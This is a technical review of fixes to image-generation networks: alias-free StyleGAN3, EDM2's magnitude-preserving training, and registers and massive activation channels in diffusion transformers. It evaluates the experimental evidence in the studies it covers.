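| Version | FID | EQ-T (dB) | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 5.14 | not measured | |
| Fourier features as input | 4.79 | 16.23 | 0.31 |
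| No noise inputs | 4.54 | 15.81 | 0.32 |
| Simplified generator | 5.21 | 19.47 | 0.21 |
| Wider margins, better upsampling filters | 6.02 | 24.62 | 0.12 |
| Filtered nonlinearities | 6.35 | 30.60 | 0.059 |
| Lower filter cutoffs | 4.78 | 43.90 | 0.013 |
| Input that the code can shift and rotate | 4.64 | 45.20 | 0.011 |
| Filters set for each layer (StyleGAN3-T) | 4.62 | 63.01 | 0.0014 |
| Rotation equivariance (StyleGAN3-R) | 4.50 | 66.65 | 0.0009 |

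The simplified generator lacks several features of StyleGAN2, including the path length penalty and the separate color pictures at each resolution. The next version computes every feature map with a margin of 10 extra grid points to keep edge effects outside the picture. It also replaces StyleGAN2's simple upsampling filter with a longer one that is closer to the ideal filter. The ideal filter would keep every wave the grid can hold and remove all faster ones.

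The filtered nonlinearities reduce the aliasing caused by the corners that ReLU creates. Each layer temporarily doubles the resolution, applies the function, filters out the waves that the original grid can't hold, and returns to the original resolution. In the earlier example, the doubled grid has 20 points, so the 6-cycle wave fits on it and the 12-cycle wave turns into one with 8 cycles. The filter removes both because they exceed 5 cycles. The remaining aliases have heights below 0.02, compared with 0.21 before. StyleGAN3 uses leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, but it also has a corner.

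Real filters cut off gradually, so with the cutoff exactly at the grid's limit, waves just above the limit were weakened by only 6 dB, to about half their original height. Lowering the cutoff in all but the highest-resolution layers weakened these waves by at least 40 dB, to a hundredth of their original height or less. The highest-resolution layers kept the old cutoff to preserve sharp detail in the finished picture.

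Karras and colleagues traced the artifacts still visible in videos to the lowest-resolution layers, whose feature maps contain a lot of detail close to the grid's limit. Setting the filters separately for each layer increased the attenuation in the first layer from 42 to 480 dB. The researchers were surprised that suppressing aliasing took more than 100 dB, far more than ordinary image processing requires.

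StyleGAN3-R also handles rotation. Its convolutions process each grid point separately, so they have no preferred direction, and most of its downsampling filters are radially symmetric. EQ-R, a measure of rotation equivariance, rose from 13.12 to 40.48 dB.

Testing one cause at a time can be misleading. Removing the noise inputs from the early network didn't help (EQ-T went from 16.23 to 15.81 dB), but putting them back into StyleGAN3-T lowered EQ-T from 63.01 to 24.46 dB. Presumably, the early network had so many other sources of position information that removing one made no difference.

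### What FID would have recommended

After the noise inputs were removed, the next three changes raised FID from 4.54 to 6.35, while the typical pixel error fell from 0.32 to 0.059. Karras and colleagues suggest that FID got worse because the filters had begun to limit what the feature maps could contain. An engineer who accepted only changes that improved FID would have stopped at 4.54, with a generator no more equivariant than the one with noise inputs.

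Knowing the final result wouldn't have changed that decision. StyleGAN3-T has an FID of 4.62 and StyleGAN3-R has 4.50, so by this measure the rest of the project achieved almost nothing. Removing one part of the finished repair, the temporary doubling of resolution, even improves StyleGAN3-R's FID from 4.50 to 4.38 and cuts training time by 35 percent, but the pixel error grows more than twentyfold.

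The experiments don't show whether FID fell from 6.35 to 4.78 because aliasing was better suppressed or because the number of feature maps changed, since both changed in the same step. The new rule for the number of maps can give a layer with a lower cutoff about 70 percent more of them. Network size has a large effect on FID. In StyleGAN3-T, doubling the number of maps reduced FID from 4.62 to 3.80, and halving it raised FID to 7.43.

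EQ-T would also be a poor guide by itself, because a generator that always produced a plain gray square would have a perfect EQ-T. Restoring the path length penalty raised StyleGAN3-T's EQ-T to 68.36 dB but worsened its FID to 5.00, and Karras and colleagues suspect that the pictures simply became blurrier.

### Coordinates inside the network

Karras and colleagues displayed the trained networks' feature maps three at a time, as red, green and blue. In StyleGAN2, all the maps seemed to encode how strong a feature was at each point, while in StyleGAN3 some seemed to encode phase, the position within a repeating wave. Two waves a quarter of a cycle apart are enough to locate any point within the cycle, so maps like these could act as coordinates on the surface of a face. The patterns looked somewhat clearer in StyleGAN3-R.

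The interpretation is plausible, because a network that can no longer rely on the pixel grid needs some other way to place hairs and pores. But it rests on example pictures, and the researchers don't report shifting or switching off these maps to see whether the details move or disappear.

This inspection came after the repair and played no part in the diagnosis. The researchers saw the symptom in finished images and explained it using signal theory and earlier studies of aliasing and borders in image classifiers. They used activations at one point, when the frequency content of the lowest-resolution layers explained the remaining artifacts. Of the repairs described so far, this one relied least on looking inside the network, although it changed nearly every operation there.

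### Costs and remaining faults

At full resolution, the new design roughly matched StyleGAN2's FID. On the unaligned faces, StyleGAN2 scored 3.79, StyleGAN3-T 3.67 and StyleGAN3-R 3.66. On centered, upright faces, StyleGAN2 was slightly better, at 2.70 compared with 2.79 for StyleGAN3-T and 3.07 for StyleGAN3-R. Training took 1,106 GPU hours for StyleGAN2, 1,576 for StyleGAN3-T and 2,248 for StyleGAN3-R, a larger increase than Karras and colleagues' phrase "only marginally costlier" suggests. The whole project took 1,876 training runs and 225 megawatt hours of electricity.

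In StyleGAN3, the teeth still don't follow the head correctly. Karras and colleagues suspect this is because the discriminator, which they left unchanged, favors front teeth at certain pixels. They haven't tested this explanation, the third they have suggested in two papers for much the same symptom.

Removing the noise may also have reduced variety. The researchers saw fewer kinds of layout in generated beach scenes than with StyleGAN2, even though FID improved from 5.03 to 4.32. The design also works poorly with training images that contain aliasing, such as pixel art or badly resized photographs, because jagged edges can't move smoothly by a fraction of a pixel. One collection of animal photographs caused so much trouble that the team used a properly resized version instead.

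*Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022), which presents a different generator, reports bands in the skin of nearly every selected StyleGAN3 face and almost hexagonal patterns in one face's glasses. The bands didn't appear in StyleGAN2's samples, and they resemble the wave patterns in StyleGAN3's feature maps. They could be a side effect of the redesign if the coordinates leak into the picture, but the paper made this comparison by eye and didn't test the cause.

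### How later researchers used the design

In *Third Time's the Charm?*, Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022) edited videos of faces with StyleGAN3 and found that it reduced texture sticking. They could also shift and rotate a face directly by changing the input waves, even when the training faces had all been upright and centered. However, the code w was harder to use for editing than in StyleGAN2 because changing one attribute more often changed others, and the score for keeping attributes separate fell from 0.54 to 0.47. Reconstructing real photographs was also slightly less accurate and took 0.52 seconds instead of 0.37. They concluded that it was "still unclear" whether StyleGAN3 was better overall.

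In *StyleGAN-XL*, Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) trained StyleGAN3 on ImageNet, a harder test because its images are more varied. At 128 × 128 pixels, the model got an FID of 53.57. They improved this to 12.24 with the same amount of computing, mostly by changing the training method, so the alias-free layers were not the main obstacle. They built on StyleGAN3-T because StyleGAN3-R produced overly symmetric, kaleidoscope-like pictures. They also brought back progressive growing, reasoning that aliasing was the main cause of sticking. At each stage they discarded the last layers before adding new ones, because the old layers would have caused aliasing in the middle of the network.

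A year later, three of StyleGAN3's designers helped build a text-to-image generator without equivariance. In *StyleGAN-T*, Sauer, Karras and colleagues (2023) returned to StyleGAN2's layers and noise inputs, keeping only the Fourier features from StyleGAN3. They give three reasons for dropping equivariance: it adds computing time, large image collections usually violate its requirements, and successful diffusion models work without it. Their new generator improved FID from 51.88 to 45.10, but it also had deeper residual layers and a stronger connection to the prompt, so the gain can't be credited to dropping equivariance.

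Details also stick to pixel positions in diffusion models. Stable Diffusion's decoder enlarges the compressed image eightfold, so shifting the starting noise by an eighth of a compressed pixel should move the picture by one pixel. In *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers made a series of these shifts. Even with a common method for keeping video frames consistent, textures stayed in place for several shifts and then jumped.

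Filters like StyleGAN3's were not enough to fix this. To see why, the researchers fed shifted copies of a photograph to the encoder, the network that compresses images, and combined the results into a compressed image with eight times the resolution. Without aliasing, this image would contain only the lowest eighth of the possible frequencies in each direction. An untrained network with the new filters came fairly close, but the unwanted higher frequencies grew during training. This evidence from the network's internal signals supports the 2021 claim that training amplifies any remaining aliasing.

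The researchers therefore added an equivariance penalty to the training objective:

$$L = \lVert f(T_\Delta(x)) - T_{k\Delta}(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

Here f is one of the model's networks and k is the factor by which it enlarges its input. During training, the penalty compares the same two pictures as EQ-T, so it discourages any aliasing that the filters don't remove. The attention layers needed a separate change because each token draws on the whole image, including whatever a shift moves in or out of view. In a series of shifted images, the tokens of every image now draw on the same reference image, both in training and in use.

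## Growing activations and weights in diffusion models

Some of the same researchers next found a fault in diffusion models that leaves no recognizable mark in an image, unlike a droplet on a face or fur that stays in place while the head turns. In *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023) plotted the sizes of a standard network's activations and weights during training and found that both grew without limit. They redesigned the layers to keep both sizes constant and called the result EDM2. FID fell from 8.00 to 2.56 with a network of about the same size.

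The NVIDIA team first became suspicious of the old network because it was so brittle. According to *Rethinking How to Train Diffusion Models*, their informal account of the project, direct attempts to improve the network usually made the results worse. Retuning all the other settings might have led to an improvement, but the next change would have required retuning them again.

### Curves that never level off

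The network was ADM, which Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 use in modified form. It is a U-Net, a mostly convolutional design in which an encoder shrinks the grid step by step and a decoder enlarges it again. Here it worked on compressed versions of 512 × 512 ImageNet photographs.

For a feature map h_i with M positions, Karras and colleagues defined the magnitude as the root mean square of its values:

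$$\mathcal{M}[h_i] = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_{i,j}^2}$$

The researchers averaged activation magnitudes over 4,096 training images, using a scale on which random values with a standard deviation of 1 have a magnitude of 1. They used the same kind of formula for the weights behind each feature map. They sorted the results into eight groups, one for each resolution in the encoder and in the decoder, and plotted the largest value in each group. The curves were still rising at the end of training.

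Activations grew even though every block contained group normalization, which rescales feature maps in groups. Each block adds its output to a main path that runs through the network, and the normalization acts only inside the blocks. Suppose the main path starts with a standard deviation of 1 and ten blocks each add independent values with the same standard deviation. The total has a standard deviation of √11, or about 3.3, and nothing prevents the blocks from adding larger values as training goes on.

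Karras and colleagues suspect that this growth keeps training from ever finishing. By the time training has adjusted a layer's weights to the size of its inputs, the inputs have grown again, so every layer is always slightly out of date.

"Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models" reports that adding group normalization to the main path too, the obvious remedy for growing activations, significantly worsened image quality. The paper suggests a possible connection with StyleGAN, where excessive normalization had led to droplet-shaped artifacts, but it does not trace the cause in the diffusion network.

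### Dividing by the expected scaling

They instead returned to the idea behind StyleGAN2's demodulation, which is to calculate how much a layer should amplify its input and to divide by that amount. Here the amount for each feature map is simply the length ‖w‖ of its weight vector w, so the layer replaces w with

$$\hat{w} = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

As in StyleGAN2, the calculation assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal magnitude. This is only approximately true, but the division still keeps large weights from directly producing large activations. Activations stopped growing, and FID fell from 6.96 to 3.75.

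The weights, however, now grew even faster than before. Since the layer divides by the length of w, doubling w has no effect on the image. The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, therefore has no component along w and is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step with learning rate α gives a new vector w′ with

$$\lVert w' \rVert^2 = \lVert w \rVert^2 + \alpha^2 \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$$

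Adding a perpendicular step of 0.1 to a unit vector increases its length to √1.01, or about 1.005. Each further step of 0.1 perpendicular to the current vector lengthens it again, so after 10,000 steps its length is about 10.

Only the direction of w matters now, and a perpendicular step of 0.1 turns a vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees but a vector of length 10 by only 0.57 degrees. The effective learning rate, the size of an update relative to the weights, has fallen tenfold even though the learning rate setting is the same. The example is fairly realistic because Adam, the optimizer used here, keeps its steps roughly constant in size, though they are not exactly perpendicular to w.

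Weights can grow in the same way even when the network doesn't divide by ‖w‖. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano et al., 2026), a study of language models, notes that noise alone tends to make updates roughly perpendicular to the weights. That would explain why the original diffusion network's weights grew too.

A falling learning rate helps training converge. But when weight growth causes the fall, the rate drops at a different speed in each layer, so some layers may stop learning too early.

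### Forcing the weights to a fixed size

For the second repair, Karras and colleagues reset every weight vector to a standard length before each training step. They also kept the division by ‖w‖, which still affects Adam even though the reset has already standardized the length. Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients. Without the division by ‖w‖, the gradients would include a component along w, which would make Adam's steps smaller than intended even though the next reset erases its effect on the weights. Hägele and colleagues saw no measurable difference when they removed this component in a language model, but their tests used a different optimizer by default, so the result doesn't settle the question for Adam.

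With fixed weights, a constant learning rate would never let the network settle. The researchers therefore lowered it on a schedule that applies equally to all layers:

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_{ref}}{\sqrt{\max(t/t_{ref},\, 1)}}$$

"Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models" uses a reference learning rate (α_ref) of 0.01, which decays with the inverse square root of the step count after 70,000 steps (t_ref). Training lasted about 1.05 million steps, so the learning rate ended near 0.0026. Activations and weights both stayed bounded, and FID improved to 3.02.

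### Group normalization, fixed functions and sums

Group normalization was now unnecessary, and it was probably harmful because it computes its scale from the whole image, the property that had led to StyleGAN's droplets. The network trained successfully without normalizing activations. It did slightly better with a few pixel normalization layers, which rescale each position separately, and FID fell to 2.71.

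These layers are on the encoder's main path, where an earlier attempt to add normalization failed. That attempt used group normalization in a network whose activations were still growing, and either difference could explain why it hurt while these layers helped.

The last repair dealt with operations that have no weights. The SiLU function, a smooth relative of ReLU, reduces standard random input to a magnitude of 0.596, so the new version divides its output by 0.596. Adding two independent signals of magnitude 1 gives a magnitude of √2. The researchers replaced such sums of a main path a and a branch b with

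$$\frac{(1-t)\,a + t\,b}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2 + t^2}}$$

The share t is now a setting and no longer depends on which signal is larger. A value of 0.3 worked best in the encoder and decoder, which makes the divisor about 0.76.

Holding every size constant was too strict, and the network needed a learned scale at its output and another for the signal that carries the class label and noise level. With both, FID reached 2.56.

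### How much of the gain came from the diagnosis?

The versions form a sequence, and each keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Version | FID | Other changes in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 8.00 | |
| Tuned settings | 7.24 | Batch size, learning rate, weighting of noise levels |
| Simplified network | 6.96 | No biases, normalized vectors in attention |
| Outputs divided by expected scaling | 3.75 | Learning rate raised from 0.0002 to 0.01 |
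| Weights forced to a fixed size | 3.02 | Learning rate falls on a schedule |
| Group normalization removed | 2.71 | Pixel normalization, small simplifications |
| Fixed functions and sums corrected | 2.56 | Learned scales, no dropout |

The second row is mostly ordinary tuning and accounts for 0.76 of the total improvement of 5.44, or 14 percent. The third row contributes 5 percent. Most of it is cleanup, but the researchers also normalized the vectors in attention because they had seen them grow and make the attention maps spiky. The remaining four rows contribute 81 percent, including 59 percent from dividing by the expected scaling.

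The 81 percent is best read as an upper limit, because those four steps also included some tuning. The learning rate rose fiftyfold in the first step. Part of that rise only kept the updates in proportion to the initial weights, which were much larger too, but the table doesn't separate the two effects. It also omits the simplified network with a falling learning rate and a comparison with weight decay, a common way to limit growth by shrinking the weights a little at every step. Karras and colleagues leave a detailed comparison with such methods to future work.

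It is also unclear how much harm the growing weights did. They grew faster after the first repair, yet FID nearly halved. The main fault is more likely to have been the growing activations, and unequal learning rates were probably a smaller one.

A separate experiment supports the point about unequal rates. Finished diffusion models use an average of the weights from the later part of training, and the best length for that average depends on how fast the weights change. The researchers varied the length for one group of weights at a time. In the tuned but unrepaired network, this could improve FID from 7.24 to about 6.5, in one case with a very short average and in another with a very long one. In the final network, it brought no significant improvement. The layers had evidently been changing at different rates, and the repairs made those rates more equal. This result is more specific than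 a better FID, since many unrelated changes could improve the score but few would equalize the rates.

The results in the table also depend on the averaging. Karras and colleagues stored snapshots during training that let them reconstruct an average of any length afterwards, and they used the best length for each version after the first. With a poorly chosen length, the final network would have looked worse than some earlier versions.

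Other scores, including recall, largely agreed with FID. The Fréchet distance improved at least as much when calculated with features from DINOv2 instead of the usual classifier.

The team then trained larger versions. The largest has 1.5 billion weights and scored 1.81, beating the previous record of 2.41 from StyleGAN-XL. Both figures use guidance, which in EDM2 means exaggerating the difference between the network's prediction and a second model's prediction that ignores the class label. Size explains part of the gain, but the 280-million-weight version already scored 2.23 with guidance, so the redesign beat the record without a larger network. StyleGAN-XL is far faster, since it makes a picture in one pass and EDM2 needs 63.

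### Is plotting magnitudes interpretability?

A magnitude curve isn't tied to the content of an image and doesn't show what a layer represents, which is what most people want from interpretability. Many engineers would call it monitoring rather than interpretability. It is also coarse, since each curve reduces a whole group of layers to one number and doesn't show which layer or feature map is responsible for any growth.

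The curves guided the repair by showing that activations were growing despite the normalization, which directed attention to the main path. They were even more useful after the first repair. FID had improved from 6.96 to 3.75, and the score gave no sign of side effects, but the curves revealed that the weights were growing faster than before.

The images gave the researchers nothing specific to go on, but they might have found the fault from theory, without measuring anything inside the network. Researchers had known since 2016 that normalized weights grow, and a diagram of the network shows that its main path has no normalization. But they could not have worked out from theory how large the growth would be in practice. This case is therefore interpretability only in a broad sense, which includes measuring what happens inside a network even if nobody can say what the measurements mean.

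### Carrying the principle into transformers

EDM2 is a U-Net, and many newer generators are diffusion transformers. Their residual stream has the same weakness, because normalization acts on what enters each attention layer or MLP and not on the running total. Bill, Perez Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Magnitude Preservation and Rotation Modulation in Diffusion Transformers*, adapted the repairs and tested them on two small models with about 8 million and 33 million weights. They used ImageNet pictures at 128 × 128 pixels and computed FID from 10,000 samples:

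| Version | Learning rate | FID, 8 million | FID, 33 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.0001 | 99.43 | 103.77 |
| Normalized vectors in attention | 0.0001 | 99.14 | 102.82 |
| Magnitude-preserving layers | 0.01 | 86.49 | 90.61 |
| Weights forced to a fixed size | 0.01 | 89.38 | 90.63 |
| No normalization of activations | 0.01 | 86.72 | 91.64 |

Magnitude-preserving layers lowered FID by about 13 percent in both models. Forcing the weights to a fixed magnitude, which had helped EDM2, made the smaller model worse and didn't affect the larger one's performance. Removing the normalization layers did little harm. Activations no longer grew from block to block, but the complete design took 8.5 percent longer to run.

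The one large improvement came in the same step as a hundredfold increase in the learning rate, so the table can't show how much the new layers contributed. All the scores are very poor by current standards, and a change that helps a small, weak model may not help a good one. Bill and colleagues leave larger models and text-to-image generation to future work.

Results on text are more encouraging, but they are indirect evidence for images. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) describes a text generator that replaces the usual additions in a diffusion transformer with steps that keep every activation vector at length 1. The generator outperformed the standard design. It rescales the activations themselves in every block, whereas EDM2 does so only in a few places.

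Hägele and colleagues compared EDM2's rule, which fixes the length of each row of a weight matrix, with rules that fix the length of each column or only the size of the whole matrix. The final losses were nearly identical, so the choice of rule seems to matter little. Adding learned scales for the rows and columns improved the results. EDM2 had removed nearly all such scales to stop sizes from drifting, but this result suggests that a network can benefit from them if training controls how fast they change.

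## Extreme activations in diffusion transformers

The magnitude curves that led to EDM2 showed whole layers growing. Many transformers also have massive activations, a few activations that are far larger than the rest, sometimes by a factor of a thousand or more. One team suppressed them because they made training unstable, while others found that trained generators make worse pictures without them.

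A transformer layer's activations form a table with a row for each token and a column for each channel. The extreme values can be in a few rows, so some tokens stand out, or in a few columns, so the same channels are large in every token. Both patterns have the same name, which makes the findings look more contradictory than they are.

### Outlier tokens in image encoders

The first pattern is common in vision transformers, which classify images or turn them into features. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced noisy feature maps in these networks, including DINOv2, to a small share of tokens with very large norms. A token's norm measures the overall size of its activations. According to the summary in *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), these outlier tokens attract a disproportionate share of attention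 but contain little information about their own patch of the image. This mainly harms tasks such as segmentation, which need a good description of every patch.

The outliers tend to appear in plain background patches, which contain little local information. The network seems to reuse these patches to store information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues therefore added a few tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. The large norms moved to the registers, and the feature maps became cleaner.

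The way attention works suggests another reason why a spare token can help. A token with query q gives token j the weight

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m)}$$

where k_j is the key of token j. The weights always add up to 1, so a token that needs nothing from the others must still draw on them. Suppose there are four tokens and each has a score q·k of 0. Each then gets a weight of 0.25. If a register with a score of 4 joins them, it takes 93 percent of the weight and leaves less than 2 percent for each of the others. If the register's own contribution is close to zero, the attention layer adds almost nothing. Without a register, an ordinary token may end up in this role, which researchers call an attention sink.

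Researchers later traced the outliers in vision transformers to a small set of neurons. At inference, they moved those neurons' large activations into an extra, untrained token, which gave much of the benefit of registers without retraining the network.

### Overflow in a rendering model

A team at Meta found extreme tokens while training Kaleido, a relative of diffusion models that takes pictures of an object or scene and generates views from other camera positions. *Scaling Sequence-to-Sequence Generative Neural Rendering* (Liu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on high-resolution images was severely unstable, which led the team to examine the activations.

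A few tokens had very large activations, which appeared suddenly at a middle layer and stayed high until the last layer. They reached about 15,000 for images 256 pixels wide and 24,000 for those 512 pixels wide. They also kept growing during training. For comparison, Liu and colleagues give typical extremes of about 200 for vision transformers and 1,000 to 2,000 for language models.

Values this large are a problem in fp16, the 16-bit number format that the team used for much of the calculation, because its largest number is 65,504. A value of 24,000 fits, but tripling it exceeds the limit, as does squaring 256. Another 16-bit format, bf16, can hold far larger numbers at lower precision, but training with it was also consistently unstable.

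The team added learnable registers to the keys and values of every attention layer. Image tokens can attend to these registers, which don't attend to anything themselves. The table compares this repair with changes to how the network receives the timestep, which indicates how noisy the image is. Quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between a generated view and the real one, computed with the same formula as EQ-T. The scores come from one of the tests on real objects, and the first row appears to be the same design without registers.

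| Version | Largest activation | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| No registers | 15,192 | 21.09 |
| One register | 398 | 21.02 |
| 32 registers | 239 | 20.59 |
| No registers, timestep can only shift activations | 6,820 | 20.56 |
| No registers, no timestep input | 4,312 | 20.38 |

One register cut the largest activation by 97 percent and didn't slow training. PSNR fell slightly, equivalent to a pixel error less than 1 percent larger, so the register neither improved the images nor noticeably hurt them. With 32 registers, the activations shrank further but image quality fell.

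Liu and colleagues say that registers made training stable, citing the drop in activations rather than a count of failed runs. The link is still convincing because numerical overflow is a known cause of training failure. The failure was easy to notice, but tracing it to a few tokens required looking at the activations.

The team also suspects, but did not test, that the extreme tokens gather information about the whole scene. Their values were largest when the training data combined synthetic objects on plain backgrounds with real scenes, two kinds of image that the network has to render differently.

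### Registers without outliers

Registers can improve generated images even when there are no outlier tokens to remove. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, trained generators that work directly on pixels and found that all their patch tokens had similar norms. Although registers were originally meant to remove outliers, adding them still lowered FID from 7.39 to 5.30 in the smallest model, and extreme norms appeared inside the registers.

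The researchers suggest that a diffusion transformer has no spare patches, because training penalizes errors in every patch, including those in the background. Registers don't count toward the training objective, so the network can use them freely. When the researchers trained probes on individual registers, some probes predicted the image's class with about 90 percent accuracy and others with only about 2 percent. The least informative registers had the largest norms. With registers, the patch tokens' norms fell, and their feature maps became smoother at high noise levels.

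Where the registers were added made a large difference. After 120 passes through the training data, the smallest model had an FID of 11.1 without registers and 6.45 with 32 registers added after the first four blocks. With registers in all twelve blocks, its FID was 11.9, slightly worse than with none.

Some generators may already have had tokens that acted as registers. One pixel-based design adds repeated copies of the class label as extra tokens. With a longer training run, Starodubcev and colleagues got an FID of 4.80 without extra tokens, 3.80 with registers and 3.71 with class tokens. About nine-tenths of the improvement from class tokens therefore came from having extra tokens, and the rest from the label. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) makes a similar claim about text tokens, mainly in the Qwen-Image generator. *JVT* (2026)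 uses registers in a pixel-based video generator.

Wu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about outliers. They found high-norm patch tokens in the middle layers of generators that work on a vision encoder's features. The clearest examples came with SigLIP 2, an encoder that has severe outliers of its own. The two groups' FIDs before and after adding registers to the generator also disagree in one row:

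| What the generator works on | Starodubcev and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7.39 → 5.30 | 30.34 → 23.14 |
| Compressed images | 10.40 → 9.40 | 16.05 → 14.47 |
| DINOv2 features | 6.58 → 7.48 | 4.11 → 3.92 |

The columns come from different models and training runs, so only the direction of each change is comparable. The last row probably reflects differences in setup, such as the size of the generator or where the registers enter it, but neither group tested this.

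Wu and colleagues also tested whether the extreme values themselves caused the harm. They excluded the tokens with the largest norms in the encoder's features, about 0.1 percent of the total, from the training objective. FID worsened slightly, from 5.89 to 6.06, whereas adding registers to the generator improved it to 5.33. They conclude that large norms are a symptom, and that the underlying problem is the loss of information about individual patches. The experiment is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that a few huge errors dominate training, but it doesn't establish that lost patch information is the cause.

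### Channels that affect fine detail

The other pattern, a few large columns, appears in several text-to-image models. In *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one channel in Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), number 810 of 1,536, that is large in every image token. SD3.5 also has one such channel, and FLUX.1 has two out of 3,072.

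The cause seems to be a scaling factor in each block. The block adds its result D_k to the residual stream z through

$$z^{k+1} = z^k + \alpha_k\, D_k(z^k, t)$$

where α_k has one entry per channel, and a small network computes it from the timestep t and the prompt. In SD3, α_k has a peak at channel 810. The channel's activations averaged about 150 and barely changed across 1,000 prompts, but they grew as the image became less noisy. Fine detail also forms late in denoising, so Gan and colleagues suspected a connection.

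To test it, they set the channel to zero after one middle block and let the rest of the network run as usual. The images kept their subject, colors and layout but lost texture and small features such as eyes and hair. Two automatic measures of how well an image matches its prompt scored the altered image higher than the original in 46.2 and 51.2 percent of cases, so they showed almost no difference. Two measures of visual appeal scored it higher in only 2.8 and 7.8 percent.

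As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen channels to zero, which had almost no visible effect. This shows that the choice of channel matters, but zeroing random channels also changes the network much less. Zeroing a value of 150 could do damage through its size alone, because the next block divides each token's channels by their standard deviation. If the other 1,535 channels have a standard deviation of 1, a single value of 150 raises the overall standard deviation to about 4, so removing it would make every other channel about four times as large after normalization. StyleGAN's droplets controlled the strength of a feature map in much the same way.

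Replacing the channel with its average value for that timestep would be a better test. This would keep the normalization nearly the same and remove only the differences between tokens and between images. If the detail survived, the channel would mainly be controlling scale rather than storing detail.

### Guiding a generator away from its damaged copy

Gan and colleagues didn't try to remove the large channels permanently. They used the damaged network as a bad example:

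$$\hat{D} = D + w\,(D - D_{damaged})$$

At each step, the sampling program compares the normal prediction D with the damaged one and shifts D further away from it. If D is 1.0 for some value, the damaged prediction is 0.8 and the guidance weight w is 1, the program uses 1.2. This requires no training. The guidance in EDM2 works similarly. So does classifier-free guidance, the standard method for text-to-image models, which compares predictions with and without the prompt.

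The table shows scores before and after adding this detail guidance. HPSv2.1 predicts human preferences, and BLIP measures how well the image matches the prompt.

| Model | Standard guidance | HPSv2.1 | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | No | 21.84 → 28.65 | 66.74 → 76.52 |
| SD3 | Yes | 28.23 → 29.87 | 87.01 → 86.32 |
| SD3.5 | No | 23.65 → 29.23 | 70.09 → 83.66 |
| SD3.5 | Yes | 29.9 → 30.7 | 92.62 → 91.61 |
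| FLUX.1 | No | 19.33 → 27.88 | 57.60 → 80.55 |
| FLUX.1 | Yes | 29.16 → 29.25 | 87.76 → 86.23 |

The large gains are in the rows without standard guidance, but people normally use guidance. With it, HPSv2.1 scores improve much less, and for FLUX.1 the improvement nearly disappears. In a separate test, 20 annotators compared 100 pairs of images per model and preferred the combination of both methods, especially for detail and color.

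The BLIP scores also give reason to doubt that these channels affect only detail. Without standard guidance, moving away from the damaged prediction greatly improved the match with the prompt. The damage may affect content too, or sharper images may be easier for BLIP to recognize.

For an older model trained on ImageNet classes, FID improved from 9.52 to 5.77 and precision from 0.66 to 0.78, but recall fell from 0.63 to 0.55. The images became more realistic but less varied, as often happens with guidance.

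### A gentler intervention and a better control

A follow-up from the same team, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, weakens the large channels gradually instead of setting them to zero throughout. The damaged copy keeps a fraction ρ of each large activation:

$$\rho_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-12\,(t - 0.5)}}$$

Here t falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). At t = 0.9 the copy keeps 99 percent of the activation, and at t = 0.1 it keeps less than 1 percent. The damage therefore comes mostly at the end, when the generator adds detail.

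This time the team also scored the random control. Without standard guidance, SD3 had an HPSv2.1 score of 21.84. Guidance based on random channels raised it to 23.42, and guidance based on the large channels to 28.65. Less than a quarter of the large channels' gain therefore comes from simply disturbing some channels, although the random channels still involve a much smaller disturbance.

The value of the new schedule is harder to judge. The follow-up reports the same scores for SD3, SD3.5 and FLUX.1 as the 2025 paper, although the method changed. It also reports 27.16 for a constant amount of weakening, whereas the 2025 paper reported 28.65 for setting the channel to zero. Gan and colleagues don't explain how these numbers relate.

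New results show modest gains from detail guidance on other generators. For FLUX.2 with standard guidance, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 30.42 to 31.06. For the video generator Wan, adding detail guidance to standard guidance raised the total score on a video benchmark from 80.29 to 81.16 for one model size and from 82.65 to 83.05 for another.

The same channels that help the generator draw hair cause problems when researchers use its activations to match parts of objects, such as an ear, between photographs. Matching usually relies on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. If two tokens share a value of 150 in one channel and have unrelated values with a standard deviation of 1 in the other 1,535, their similarity is about 0.94, so almost any two patches look alike. On one matching benchmark, reducing the dominance of these channels raised accuracy from 29.9 to 64.7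 percent.

### Moving channels between images

In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) argue that channels with large activations carry the content of an image as well as its detail. They studied FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5. For each image and layer, they ranked channels by the absolute value of their average activation.

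Setting the top channels to zero at every layer and denoising step sharply reduced both image quality and agreement with the prompt. Doing the same to the lowest-ranked channels had little effect. As in the earlier work, this control removes much smaller values, so the comparison can't show whether the damage comes from what the top channels represent or from the size of their values.

The largest channels contain information about layout. The researchers used only the 12 largest channels to divide the image tokens into two groups, then compared the result with an outline of the main subject. In FLUX.2-klein, the average overlap score reached about 0.5 in the best layer. The 12 smallest channels scored about 0.2, and random channels scored in between.

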